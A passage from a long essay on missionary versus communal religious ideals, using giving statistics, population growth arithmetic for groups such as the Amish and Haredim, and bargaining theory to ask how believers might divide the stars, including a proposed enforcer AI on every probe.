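This seems to contradict the worldwide table, in which the missions' share of giving more than doubled after 1900. This may be partly because money moved out of the denominations. In the same table, parachurch bodies (Christian organisations outside any one church, including many mission agencies) and other institutions received an eighth of all giving in 1900 and 60% in 2023. A donor who once gave to missions through the collection plate may now send a cheque to an agency, and the two-cent figure doesn't include that gift.

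Some groups are also much more committed than the averages suggest. WORLD's *Who gives two cents for missions?* describes a Presbyterian church in Chonju, South Korea, that spent 70 cents of every dollar on missions and maintained its own congregation on the other 30.

### People

There were about 440,000 foreign missionaries in 2023, or one per 5,900 Christians. The ratio had risen from one per 9,000 in 1900 to one per 4,700 in 2000 before falling. Evangelical Focus' *The Global South concentrates the growth of Christianity, new study confirms* (2026) puts the latest number of missionaries at 455,000 and reports a projection of almost 700,000 by 2075. With nearly 3.7 billion Christians expected by then, the ratio would be about one per 5,300.

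Far more people work for churches in their own countries. Zurlo and colleagues count 13.6 million of them, or one for every 190 Christians. Many are pastors who mostly look after believers, although some spend their days preaching to nonbelievers.

Some churches send many more missionaries per member than average. Assemblies of God World Missions' *Vital Stats* (2026) gives one missionary for every 1,000 adherents in the United States, about six times the worldwide rate. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints had about 74,000 full-time teaching missionaries and 17.5 million members at the end of 2024, or one missionary for every 236 members.

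Of all Latter-day Saints, 0.42% are now serving as missionaries. This share is small partly because service is short, usually two years for young men and 18 months for young women. If every member served two years in a life of 80, 2.5% would be serving at any time, so the actual share is consistent with roughly one member in six serving. Missionaries and their families pay much of the missionaries' living costs, so some of this effort doesn't appear in a church's accounts.

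The Tablighi Jamaat, a Muslim revival movement that Muhammad Ilyas founded near Delhi in the 1920s, relies almost entirely on part-time volunteers. It asks followers to go on preaching tours for three days a month, 40 days a year and four months at least once in their lives. Someone who went on all the monthly and yearly tours would spend about a fifth of the year preaching. The movement keeps no membership rolls, and estimates of its following range from 12 million to 80 million. If 1.2 million people, a tenth of the lowest estimate, each gave 40 days a year, they would do as much preaching as about 130,000 full-time missionaries.

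However, they preach almost entirely to other Muslims, whom they urge to pray and dress as the Prophet did. In Goodman's terms, this is closer to educating than to proselytizing. A believer can therefore devote much of his time to a mission and still care mainly about his own community.

### Would richer believers spend more on missions?

People who can barely afford a roof and a pastor will pay for those first. They may give little to missions only because they are poor. If so, a much richer community with the same values might spend nearly everything on missions.

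Suppose a believer spends money on family and congregation until those needs are met at L dollars a year, and gives all the rest to missions. With an income of y, the share that goes to missions is

share = 1 − L/y when y is above L, and 0 otherwise

The average Christian in the 2023 table has an income of about $21,500 a year. If L is $1 million, a believer with that income gives nothing to missions. The same believer would give half of a $2 million income and 99.9% of a $1 billion income. Anyone who studied this believer's accounts at $21,500 a year would conclude that missions did not matter to them.

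Forethought makes this argument in general form. It expects people with millions of times today's wealth to spend most of it on whichever of their aims satiates most slowly, and notes that such aims could be ideological. A linear universal mission is an obvious candidate.

A sceptic would reply that believers don't care much about missions, and that if they spend a tenth of a percent of their income on them at every level of income, they will still do so when they are rich. Christians' average income in dollars was more than 40 times as high in 2023 as in 1900, partly because of inflation, but the share that went to missions rose only from 0.07% to 0.10%. In 2015 a post from the Lausanne Movement's *Christianity 2015* described the trend as encouraging because mission income was growing faster than personal income and had reached 0.107% of it, but by 2023 the share was slightly lower.

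Rich people help somewhat in deciding between these views, since their personal needs should be closer to met. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires, who hold about $16 trillion, could earn $800 billion a year without touching their capital, and that they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Few billionaires are missionaries, so this is weak evidence about believers, but it counts against the idea that wealth alone makes people generous. American church members are a closer test. They became several times richer over the last century, but the share of their donations sent overseas through their denominations fell.

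empty tomb, inc., which campaigns for more mission giving, blames the leaders. On its account two world wars and the Depression interrupted the enthusiasm of Mott's generation, and by the time affluence spread in the 1950s churches no longer agreed on what to do with it. That may be so, but an ideal that depends so heavily on fundraising is probably not one that most donors hold very strongly.

Another excuse for churches is that most of their money goes on salaries and buildings, which become more expensive as a country gets richer. An American congregation with five times the income of its grandparents' generation may therefore feel no closer to meeting its own needs. Great abundance would change this only if labour became cheap too.

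The low share cannot mean that the work is almost finished. Zurlo and colleagues estimate that the share of the world's population that Christian missions had not reached fell from 54% in 1900 to 28% in 2023, but that the number of unreached people rose from 880 million to 2.25 billion. Some missions do have a goal that could be completed. The Assemblies of God describes a people as unreached if no more than 2% of its members are believers, so a donor who wanted only to bring every people above that threshold would eventually have nothing left to fund, however rich he became.

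The sceptic's reading fits the record better for most Christians. But the record covers people who became several times richer, and the resources of space would make believers millions of times richer or more, so it is weak evidence for either reading. A minority could also change the total. Suppose 99 believers in 100 always give missions 0.1% of their wealth, and the other gives everything above a fixed need. If they are all equally and enormously wealthy, missions receive about 1.1% of the total, roughly 11 times the share they receive now. Even if the share stayed at 0.1%, missions would receive 10¹⁵ of 10¹⁸ stars, far more than all the communal ideals could use.

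### Catholics and proselytism

Traditions' views on missions also change. The Catholic Church has moved some way towards offering since 1965, when the Second Vatican Council issued *Nostra Aetate*, its declaration on other religions. *Nostra Aetate* states that the Church rejects nothing "true and holy" in them and must always proclaim Christ. About six weeks later, the council issued a decree on missions that called the Church missionary by its very nature, and a declaration on religious freedom that ruled out coercion and unworthy kinds of persuasion.

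John Paul II worried that Catholics had accepted only half of this teaching. In *Redemptoris Missio* (1990) he argued that missions were still urgent, because the number of people who did not know Christ had almost doubled since the Second Vatican Council. His successor Benedict XVI said in Brazil in 2007 that the Church does not engage in proselytism and grows "by attraction". Francis repeated the phrase in *Evangelii Gaudium* (2013), and reportedly told an Italian journalist the same year that proselytism was solemn nonsense.

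The popes were using "proselytism" more narrowly than this discussion does. In 2007 the Vatican's doctrinal office explained that the word had come to mean spreading religion by methods that fail to respect people's freedom. Francis objected to pressure, but in the same document that praised attraction, he wrote that everyone has a right to receive the gospel and that Christians must proclaim it without excluding anyone. N is therefore as large as ever, though the means and, to some extent, the measure of success have changed.

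The Church went further with Jews. A Vatican commission stated in 2015 that the Church neither runs nor supports any institutional mission directed at them, though individual Catholics should still bear witness to their faith with humility. This reduces the number of people the organised mission addresses by only about 15 million.

Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, has so far taken the same position. In his inaugural homily he said that the task is never to capture people by force, religious propaganda or power, and called on the Church to offer God's love to everyone. A future pope could choose differently, since the older, more demanding texts are all still in force.

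### Hindus who convert others

Some Hindus, however, have sought converts. Two years after Müller classed Brahmanism as non-missionary, the reformer Dayananda Saraswati founded the Arya Samaj in Bombay. Its members adapted an old purification rite, *shuddhi*, to bring Muslims and Christians into the Hindu fold. In the 1920s Swami Shraddhananda led a campaign that converted tens of thousands of Malkana Rajputs, a north Indian community of Muslims who had kept many Hindu customs. Gandhi disapproved because he thought that Hinduism had no place for such proselytism and that the Arya Samaj had copied it from the Christians.

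The Vishva Hindu Parishad, a nationalist organisation founded in 1964, and its allies now hold similar ceremonies under the name *ghar wapsi* ("homecoming"). The name implies that Indian Muslims and Christians are really Hindus whose ancestors strayed, so bringing them back is not conversion. Several Indian states that restrict conversion partly accept this reasoning and exempt people who return to a former or ancestral religion.

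The ideal of making every Indian a Hindu is hard to classify as either communal or universal. It extends to well over 200 million Indians who have not asked to become Hindus, but not to a Christian in Brazil. The International Society for Krishna Consciousness, which an Indian monk founded in New York in 1966, has a wider aim. Its members recruit from every nation and cite a prophecy that people will sing Krishna's name in every town and village on Earth.

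Ilyas began his preaching tours in Mewat, a region south of Delhi, partly because he feared that Hindu campaigners from the Arya Samaj would convert the Muslims there. These Muslims had likewise kept many Hindu customs.

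## Which kind of tradition grows

Ilyas was afraid of losing people to rival preachers, but a tradition's size also depends on how many children its members have and what share of those children stay. Two of the fastest-growing religious communities in rich countries, the Amish and Israel's Haredim, make hardly any converts. If they kept growing at their present rates, fulfilling their modest ideals would eventually take enormous resources.

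### The growth rule

Let F be the number of children the average woman in a community has. Let r be its retention, the share of children raised there who remain as adults, and let k be the number of outsiders each adult converts over a generation. Every child has two parents, so the community has F/2 children per adult. The next generation of adults, as a multiple of the present one, is then

g = (F/2) · r + k

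A community with six children per woman, 85% retention and no converts has a g of 3 × 0.85 = 2.55. A missionary group with 1.8 children per woman and 80% retention gets only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from its own families. It needs 0.28 converts per member to avoid shrinking, and 1.83 to keep pace with the first community. To keep pace, the average member has to win one convert every 15 years or so, and the average convert then has to do the same.

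The rule leaves out deaths in childhood, and it gives growth per generation rather than per year. A community that grows by a factor of 2.55 each generation doubles in about 18 years if parents are 25 on average when their children are born, and in about 22 years if they are 30. Early marriage therefore speeds up growth even when families are no larger.

Conversion slows as it succeeds, because missionaries run out of people to convert. Suppose members meet others at random, and let p be the share of the population that already belongs. Then

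k = k₀ · (1 − p)

where k₀ is the number of converts each member would make if everyone they met were an outsider. If k₀ is 1.83, k has fallen to 0.92 by the time half the population has joined. If the total population stays constant, the missionary group stops growing at a share of about 85%. At that point its converts only make up for small families and departures.

Early Christianity probably reached this limit. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) that 1,000 Christians in AD 40 could have become about 34 million by 350 if their number grew by 40% a decade. His starting figure is a guess, and he thought Christians also had larger families than pagans. That rate is only 3.4% a year, so large-scale conversion can match the growth of very fertile communities for centuries. But the Roman Empire had perhaps 60 million people, and at the same rate the number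 of Christians would have exceeded its entire population within another 20 years.

A missionary group can keep growing if another group keeps supplying recruits. In the example, the fertile community raises three children per adult and loses 15% of them, or 0.45 people per adult. If all these leavers joined the missionary group, it would eventually grow as fast as the fertile community, by a factor of 2.55 per generation, and settle at about a quarter of that community's size (0.45 divided by 2.55 − 0.72). This depends on the fertile community's children being free to leave.

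### Amish and Haredi growth

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish adults and children lived in North America in June 2026. They had 3,285 church districts, 171 more than a year earlier. Families have five or more children on average, at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults, and only a few outsiders have ever joined. The estimate relies on almanacs, settlement directories, local informants and the reports that correspondents send to Amish newspapers.

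According to Elizabethtown College, the Amish population doubles about every 20 years, but the college's own figures suggest slightly slower growth. The population has grown 32% since 2017, a rate that would double it in about 22 years. At last year's rate of 2.5%, doubling would take 28 years, but an estimate for a single year could easily be off, so the lower rate may not be a real slowdown. The growth rule also suggests slower growth than the college states. Five children per family and 85% retention multiply the population by only 2.1 per generation, and doubling in 20 years would require closer to six children per family.

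Haredim are strictly Orthodox Jews who follow rabbinic authority, live largely apart from other Israelis and want men to devote themselves to studying Torah. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) puts their number in Israel at 1.31 million, or 12.9% of the population. The report identifies Haredim by applying an algorithm to government records, including where people live and which schools they attended. Haredi women have 6.2 children on average. About 13.5% of young Haredim leave the community, while 1.5% of young non-Haredi Jews join it. Births and deaths alone would increase the Haredi population by 3.85% a year, but departures reduce this to 3.45%.

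*Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) gives a higher count of 1.45 million and a growth rate of 4.2%. At that rate the population doubles in 17 years, compared with 20 years at the lower rate.

Estimates of retention also differ. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews* found that about 13.3% of people aged 20 to 64 had left the Haredi community, close to Regev and Miletzky's estimate, and that 4.9% of national-religious Jews and 1.0% of secular Jews had joined it. Ynet's *Switching sides* reports a Pew survey in which more than 90% of those raised Haredi had stayed. But Pew interviewed only 591 Jewish adults, of whom perhaps 60 grew up Haredi. It found that fewer than 1% of Israeli Jews had been raised Haredi and left, which is about five people at most in the sample, so the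 larger data sets are a better guide.

Among Haredim, the Lubavitch Hasidim, also known as Chabad, work hardest to win over other Jews. They make up only 4% of Israel's Haredim, though many of their emissaries live abroad.

Births per Haredi woman fell from 7.5 in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023, according to Cahaner and Malach. Regev and Miletzky calculate that if the average stayed at 6.2, there would be 5.1 million Haredim in 2065, or 23% of Israelis. An average of five would give 3.8 million, or 18%. Both shares are far below the 32% that government statisticians had projected. All Israel News reports another forecast from the Israel Democracy Institute, which puts the share at 24.4% in 2050.

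Differences in fertility within the community could slow the fall in its average. Hasidic women have seven children on average, compared with 5.3 among Sephardic Haredim, whose families came from North Africa and the Middle East. If both groups retained the same share of their children, the ratio of Hasidim to Sephardic Haredim would rise by about a third each generation, so the most fertile group would gradually have more weight in the community's average.

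### Gains and losses from switching

Pew Research Center calculated how many people had left or joined each large religious group for every 100 who were raised in it. It used surveys of people aged 18 to 54 from 117 countries and territories with 92% of the world's population, and assumed that nobody switched in the rest. Combining these rates with its fertility figures for 2010–2015 gives a rough growth factor for each group:

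| | Children per woman | Left, per 100 raised | Joined, per 100 raised | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 3.1 | about 1 | about 1 | 1.55 |
| Christians | 2.7 | 17.1 | 5.5 | 1.19 |
| No religion | 1.7 | 7.5 | 24.2 | 0.99 |
| Buddhists | 1.6 | 22.1 | 12.3 | 0.72 |

Müller's three missionary religions are at the top, near the middle and at the bottom of this table, and none of them gains much from switching. Muslims gain about as many people as they lose, as do Hindus, whose religion Müller considered non-missionary. Christians gain about 0.07 converts per adult, one twenty-fifth of what the missionary group in the example needed to keep pace. Of the groups for which Pew gives worldwide rates, only people with no religion gain overall, mostly from people leaving Christianity.

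The factors are projections for a generation ahead, so they can differ from recent changes. For example, the share of people with no religion rose slightly between 2010 and 2020, even though they have small families. Growth also depends on age. In 2010, 35% of Muslims were under 15, compared with 19% of people with no religion, so the number of Muslims would have kept growing faster for decades even if family sizes had immediately become equal.

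Pew's figures include conversions from Hinduism to Christianity but not from Catholicism to Pentecostalism, so a church's missions could convert millions of other Christians without changing the table.

According to Christianity Today, the fertility gap between religious and nonreligious Americans has recently grown to a record size, but it probably won't keep church membership stable because too many people are leaving religion.

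### Strict churches and large families

Dean Kelley, an official of the National Council of Churches, argued in 1972 that conservative American churches were growing because they made strict demands on their members. Christianity Today's *Tell Me Again* (2004) credits him with setting the terms of the debate for three decades. Most later writers wanted to know why Protestants were leaving mainline denominations, such as the Methodists and Episcopalians, for conservative ones, such as the Southern Baptists.

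Hout, Greeley and Wilde (2001), in *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States*, found that the premise was wrong. They used a national survey that had asked Americans since 1974 which denomination they grew up in, which they belonged to now and how many children they had. Between Protestants born in 1903 and those born in 1973, the mainline share fell by 22 percentage points. They built a model that reproduced this fall almost exactly, then ran it with one cause of change at a time:

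| Only source of change in the model | Share of the mainline decline it explains |
|---|---|
| Conservative women had more children, and had them earlier | 76% |
| Fewer conservatives switched to mainline churches | 36% |
| Mainline Protestants switched to conservative churches | 4% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because each comes from a separate run. Mainline Protestants had always switched to conservative churches at about the same rate, so their switching could not explain a change. But conservatives who had risen in the world became less likely to join more respectable churches. Among conservatives with more education than their parents, the share who moved to a mainline church fell from 27% among those born in 1925 to 11% among those born in 1973.

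These conservative churches did not have a communal ideal. The classification that Hout and colleagues used lists seeking converts as one of their defining features, yet they grew mainly through their own children. Their fertility advantage had nearly disappeared by the end of the period. Conservative women born early in the century had about one more child than mainline women, but among women born in 1951 the gap was only 0.15 children.

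Kelley could still be right that strictness makes a church strong. In the 1990s the economist Laurence Iannaccone explained how it might. Worship is better when everyone sings, gives and turns up, but some people are tempted to enjoy the services without contributing, and a church can't easily detect them. If it requires unusual dress or forbids alcohol, half-hearted members will decide membership isn't worth it and leave, and the remaining members will be more committed on average. But a church that demands too much will drive away committed people as well.

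The sociologist Gerald Marwell replied that nobody yet knew whether strict churches were strong, let alone why. In 2003, Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler provided stronger evidence from a study of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more of their members, but secular communes did not. This supports the idea that strictness helps a religious community survive. It is weaker evidence about whether strict communities win converts, and the Amish, who are very strict, win hardly any.

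The Shakers came from England to America in 1774 under their leader, Ann Lee. They had strict rules and no births, because every member had to be celibate. With F at zero, the growth rule reduces to g = k, so each Shaker had to bring in one lasting replacement. For a while they brought in more, and by the middle of the nineteenth century they had several thousand members. They also raised orphans, but most of these children left when they grew up. Converts became scarce after the Civil War, and only two or three Shakers remain, in a single village in Maine.

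Over thousands of years, competition between whole societies may have mattered more than any of this. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan argued in *Big Gods* (2013) that people who believe a powerful god is watching them are more willing to cooperate with strangers. Societies with such gods could therefore grow larger, and their religions spread through conquest, imitation and higher birth rates. He thinks this is why most believers today belong to a few religions that began small.

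Critics have questioned both the experiments and the history behind this account. In one well-known experiment, people reminded of God gave more money to a stranger, but two other psychologists repeated it with many more participants in 2015 and found no effect. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues reported in *Nature* that societies had usually become large before they believed in moralising gods. Norenzayan and others showed that this result depended on treating missing evidence as evidence that people did not believe in such gods. Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021 but later published a new analysis that reached much the same conclusion.

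Even if Norenzayan is right about the past, his mechanism might be weak in space. It depends on societies fighting, trading with and copying one another, which would be harder for settlers around distant stars.

### How births enlarge a small claim

The energy budget for communal ideals assumed a fixed population. If a community doubles every 20 years, its claim on resources doubles too.

This happened on a small scale in western Canada. The Hutterites are Anabaptists like the Amish, but they own everything in common and live in colonies of about 100 people. Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer, who studied their population in the 1950s, found that it grew from 443 in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, doubling about every 16 years. Women who had finished having children had more than ten on average. When a colony grew too large, it bought land and half its members moved there.

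Many of their neighbours in Alberta objected to this. In 1942 the province banned land sales to Hutterites and enemy aliens. A 1947 law replaced the ban with limits. A new colony could own no more than 6,400 acres, or ten square miles, and had to be at least 40 miles from any other colony. If colonies had filled the province at that spacing, there would have been one for about every 1,400 square miles, and Hutterites would have owned less than 1% of Alberta.

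The Hutterites founded new colonies in Saskatchewan and Montana instead. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law in 1969, ruling that it concerned land rather than religion, and a new provincial government repealed it a few years later. The Hutterites never asked anyone else to live as they did or tried to own the province. Their neighbours objected to the number of colonies rather than to what any single colony needed.

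In space the same process would run into larger limits. A community of 400,000 people using 10 kilowatts each uses 4 × 10⁹ watts. The Sun gives off about 10¹⁷ times as much, or 56 doublings. If the community doubled every 20 years, it would use the Sun's whole output after about 1,100 years. If each person used 100 times as much power, this would happen only about 130 years sooner.

After that, the speed of light limits growth. If the community's ships leave for other stars at nearly the speed of light on the day it starts using all of the Sun's output, the number of stars they could reach grows with the cube of the time since departure, while the population would keep doubling. With some 15,000 stars within 100 light years, each a tenth as bright as the Sun, it would take a little over 300 years for the population to need more power than all the stars within reach could supply. A thousand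 years after departure, the supply would be growing by only 0.3% a year, so families could be barely larger than needed to replace themselves.

No community is likely to double 56 times in a row. Hutterite families, for example, have shrunk by roughly half since 1950 without coercion. But even a community that grew by only 1% in each generation would use the Sun's whole output in about 100,000 years, a short time compared with the life of a star. A communal ideal can stay satiable for good only if the community that holds it eventually stops growing.

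Some believers want growth for its own sake. The American Protestants of the Quiverfull movement refuse contraception and take their name from Psalm 127, which compares children to the arrows in a warrior's quiver. If they also convert outsiders and keep their children in the faith, all three terms of the growth rule contribute to their growth.

### Would settling space favour expansionists?

People who leave Earth early and travel fast will reach empty places first. "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, models what this might lead to. Colonists at each stop can use local resources to live well or to launch more and faster ships, and those who devote the most to ships have the most descendants at the frontier. After many stops, nearly everyone at the frontier behaves this way, whatever the original settlers valued. Hanson feared that they would waste much of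 what they passed, because nobody owns the next star until somebody arrives.

More recently, Hanson has applied similar reasoning to Earth. Because most of the world has too few children to replace itself, he expects insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and Haredim to make up a growing share of humanity, and thinks they may dominate it within a few centuries. This is arithmetically possible, since the Amish would pass ten billion in about 290 years if they doubled every 20. But the projection assumes that they could buy enough land and that none of the pressures now shrinking Haredi family size would affect them.

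Different groups do well in Hanson's two forecasts. Insular groups keep their children in the group partly by limiting contact with outsiders and modern technology, which would make it hard for them to build starships. They might fill one planet and spread no further unless someone else carried them. At the frontier, people who want to keep moving have the advantage, including missionaries who hope to found churches around every star.

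In 2023 the researcher Jim Buhler called the general claim the "grabby values" selection thesis. He argued that agents whose values favour taking resources will tend to end up controlling most of them, whether the competition is within a civilisation or between civilisations. If so, believers who want ever more worshippers have an advantage over those content to stay in one valley.

Carl Shulman, who writes about advanced AI and the long-term future, had already given a reason in 2012 to think such selection would be weak. Almost any group with long-term aims should expand first and pursue those aims later, because the resources will be useful whatever those aims are. A group that hopes to fill the galaxy with monasteries can send the same fast probes as a group that cares only about sending probes, and build the monasteries once the frontier has moved on. Both would then expand equally fast,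 so the race would not select between them.

Shulman's argument works for linear ideals but not for most communal ones. An Amish district has no reason to race others for a million stars, because it would have no use for them. It might still do so if it feared its neighbours or expected a great many descendants. Otherwise, people with communal ideals would end up with a tiny share of the stars, but this would not be a loss to them as long as others left them what they needed.

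Selection also needs time. Forethought considers a slower version, in which people who care as much about the distant future as about the present save more and perhaps have more children, until their descendants control most wealth. It points out that such people could be patient in pursuit of almost any goal, including that of a mistaken ideology. They might also gain their wealth too late. If people make the main decisions about space soon, and those decisions last, the result will depend on who has power at the time.

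If people divided the stars 30 years from now, there would be about 1.2 million Amish, still a tiny minority. If they waited 300 years and Amish growth never slowed, most people might be Amish. An early and lasting decision would therefore favour traditions that are already large, most of which are missionary.

### Would reflection change believers' minds?

The balance between communal and universal ideals could also shift if believers reconsider what their faith requires. Forethought expects advanced AI to give people far more scope to do this, for example by simulating what they would conclude after millions of years of thought. But it doubts that most people would act on the results. Some would accept only conclusions that leave certain starting beliefs untouched, including religious ones. Others would see their more reflective self as a stranger whose opinions they need not follow. Even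 good arguments might not persuade them, just as a Sumerian priest would have struggled to see why online privacy matters.

This is a conjecture about psychology, and Forethought offers no survey to back it, but data on religious switching give it some indirect support. Pew Research Center cites an American survey of people aged 65 and over who had left their childhood religion, 75% of whom said they had left by age 30. If people who lived for centuries followed the same pattern, most would settle their religion very early and spend the rest of their lives reasoning within it.

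Even so, a believer can change his views greatly without ever questioning the starting points. A follower of Teitelbaum who refuses to ask whether God exists might still ask an adviser how best to keep the three oaths, learn that Maimonides called them allegorical, and conclude that Jews may work for redemption after all. A Christian who reads "make disciples" as offering the gospel could decide on closer study that it means conversion, or the reverse. The size of a believer's claim can therefore change a great deal even if his beliefs about God and scripture stay fixed.

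The growth rule gives another reason to doubt that free reflection will become common among believers. A community that loses many young people because they question their upbringing grows more slowly than an equally fertile community whose children rarely question theirs. Over many generations, a growing share of believers would have been raised by parents who never seriously doubted their faith or who doubted it and stayed.

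## Dividing resources between a community and an expanding mission

Believers who never question their premises will still have to share the universe with people who hold different ones. Bargaining theory can show what a community with a small claim would get if it divided the stars with a mission that wants ever more worshippers. The split depends heavily on what each party has before they start bargaining.

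### Two rules for one division

Let x be the community's share. The community values it at min(x/s, 1), and the mission values what remains at 1 − x. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Suppose at first that each gets nothing, for example because nobody may launch a ship until both agree.

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. Here that product is

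min(x/s, 1) · (1 − x)

Below s, this equals x(1 − x)/s, which rises until x reaches 1/2. Above s, the first factor stays at 1, so every further star for the community lowers the product. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore

x = min(s, 1/2)

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, defines it by way of an "ideal point", which combines the most that each party could get without leaving the other worse off than if talks failed. The parties move in a straight line from the disagreement point towards the ideal point and stop at the last division that is feasible. Each then gets the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. Here both could hope for 1, so x/s = 1 − x, which gives

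x = s/(1 + s)

| | Community's share | Community's ideal realised | Mission's ideal realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.01, Nash | 1% | 100% | 99% |
| s = 0.01, Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.99% | 99% | 99% |
| s = 0.8, Nash | 50% | 62.5% | 50% |
| s = 0.8, Kalai-Smorodinsky | 44.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

If the community needs only 1% of the resources, the choice of rule hardly matters. If it needs 80%, the two parties seriously compete, and the rules differ in who benefits when the community learns to live on less. Suppose the share it needs falls from 80% to 60%. Under Nash's rule, the community still gets half the resources, so it reaches 83% of its ideal and the mission gains nothing. Under the other rule, the community's share drops to 37.5%, and both parties reach 62.5% of their ideals.

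The two rules share most of their principles. Under both, no other outcome would be better for both parties, parties in the same position are treated alike, and the result does not depend on the units in which each party measures value. Nash also required that removing options the parties would not have chosen leave the result unchanged. Kalai and Smorodinsky instead required that a party not lose when its own options improve. Rachmilevitch explains that no rule can meet all of these conditions. Both rules still take each party at least halfway from the disagreement point to its best outcome.

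Neither rule accounts for population, so a few hundred villagers get the same weight as a church of a billion. The parties could instead be weighted by population. If a is the community's share of all people, raising its gain to the power a and the mission's to the power 1 − a gives x = min(s, a). The 421,200 Amish would be about 0.004% of ten billion people, and 0.004% of the stars is still far more than they could use.

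A change in the disagreement point can harm the community more than a change in its bargaining weight. If the mission could take everything by force when talks failed, it would have nothing to gain from talking, and the community might get nothing.

If talks fail, the parties could also fall back on a lottery. This suits problems in which nobody can literally walk out, such as moral uncertainty, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* as a negotiation between the rival moral theories that one person half believes. Suppose that a coin toss would decide which party divides the stars, and that the community needs only 1% of them (s = 0.01). If everyone knows that the community would keep only its 1% after winning, the mission expects 99.5% from the toss and has no reason to concede more than 0.5%, which is half of what the community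 needs. If the community would keep everything, the mission expects only 50% and will gladly concede the full 1%. A community known for modesty therefore gets less from the talks than a greedy one.

### Starting from equal shares

If everyone receives an equal share before any bargaining, dividing the 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars among ten billion people gives each person 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ stars. An Amish district, which has about 128 members on average, needs less than one star but would own roughly ten billion to a trillion.

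Whether the shares are equal hardly matters to such a community. *If stars were given out today* uses a higher count of stars and finds that dividing them by present wealth would give each owner about 4.4 million stars per US dollar. Someone with a single dollar would have more than enough for a communal life. A mission with a linear ideal, by contrast, would care a great deal whether its members were rich.

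The community's needs are already met, so it can no longer gain from trading stars. The mission wants the surplus but can offer only things the community doesn't want. Both bargaining rules are defined for cases where some agreement would leave both parties better off, and no such agreement exists here. The community has no reason to sell or to refuse, so where the surplus goes depends on its minor preferences.

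Suppose it has one such wish, which the mission could grant at a cost of c stars. Let T be the surplus and q the part of the wish the mission grants, from 0 to 1. If the community hands over the whole surplus in return, the product of the gains is proportional to

q · (T − c · q)

This is largest at q = T/(2c), or at q = 1 if that is smaller. The mission therefore grants the whole wish if doing so takes no more than half the surplus. The strength of the community's wish makes no difference, because Nash's rule does not depend on the units of value. For example, a district with a trillion useless stars could trade half a trillion of them for something it only faintly wanted.

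### What the surplus could buy

A community might ask for isolation. If the Milky Way's 200 billion stars were also divided equally, each person would get 20, and a district would get about 2,600. An empty zone 100 light years deep contains some 15,000 stars, nearly six times as many, so the district would have to trade distant stars for near ones. Forethought expects such trades to remain worthwhile however advanced technology becomes, since some groups will value particular places and others will care only about quantity. The number of distant stars the district gave up for each near one would depend on how many other people wanted to live close to home.

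Leaving the visible stars untouched would also take only a small share of the galaxy. The roughly 9,000 stars visible to the naked eye equal the Milky Way shares of 450 people, so the Navajo Nation, with several hundred thousand members, could own them all and leave them alone if it were allowed to choose which stars it received. A surplus could also pay loggers or mining companies to stay off a sacred mountain, but it could not satisfy a second people who held the same ground sacred, as at the Temple Mount.

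Permanence is the hardest part of a division of resources to secure, because the mission would get its stars at once, while the community would need protection for as long as it lasted. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) illustrates the problem with two traders, one on Earth and one in the Andromeda galaxy. If one cheats, the other keeps his side of the bargain for about two million years before he finds out. Similarly, if a galaxy were conquered, its neighbours might not learn of it for millions of years, and they might then choose not to intervene.

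The proposed remedy is a superintelligent AI called the nightwatchman, after Nozick's term for a minimal state. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry one powerful enough to stop settlers from seizing other people's stars or creating suffering on a vast scale. It could also enforce contracts between distant parties who asked it to. Otherwise people would govern themselves as they liked.

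An Amish district could then sell its surplus for a promise of protection and expect the buyer to keep that promise. But the nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility around a star, and people who keep television out of their homes may not want a superintelligence monitoring their star system. Forethought concedes that its plan conflicts with some ideas of privacy and self-determination, and that bad rules, once installed everywhere, could last forever. It would oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would keep to their narrow task.

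It also suggests that the enforcers could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted out of reach of one another. Neighbours in the same galaxy could still reach each other, so a community that had made concessions in return for permanence should examine that provision carefully. Without an enforcer, the community could hand over its stars in stages and stop if the mission broke its word, since it would lose nothing by waiting.

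### Selling, giving or keeping

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* would ban sales of cosmic shares, their use as collateral and thousand-year leases. It objects to the ending of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and which its publisher presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In that ending, people can sell their claims to space, and today's wealth turns into lasting ownership of galaxies. The post compares this to the privatisation of Soviet industry, when ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade.

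According to the post, the resources probably wouldn't lie idle, since nearly everyone would find some use for their share. People with communal ideals are the likely exception. If they made up half of humanity and nobody could transfer their share, almost half of all stars might stay unused. Missionaries who wanted worshippers around every star would lose half the stars to neighbours who gained nothing from them, although the outcome would please people who wanted the stars left alone.

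*Splitting the Sun Equally* suggests a compromise between a market and a ban, in which holders assign their shares directly to projects they want built. An Amish family might choose a Mennonite mission, and a follower of Teitelbaum might avoid any project that could look like hastening redemption. If most people have communal ideals, their passing preferences would direct more of the universe than the missionaries' deepest convictions.

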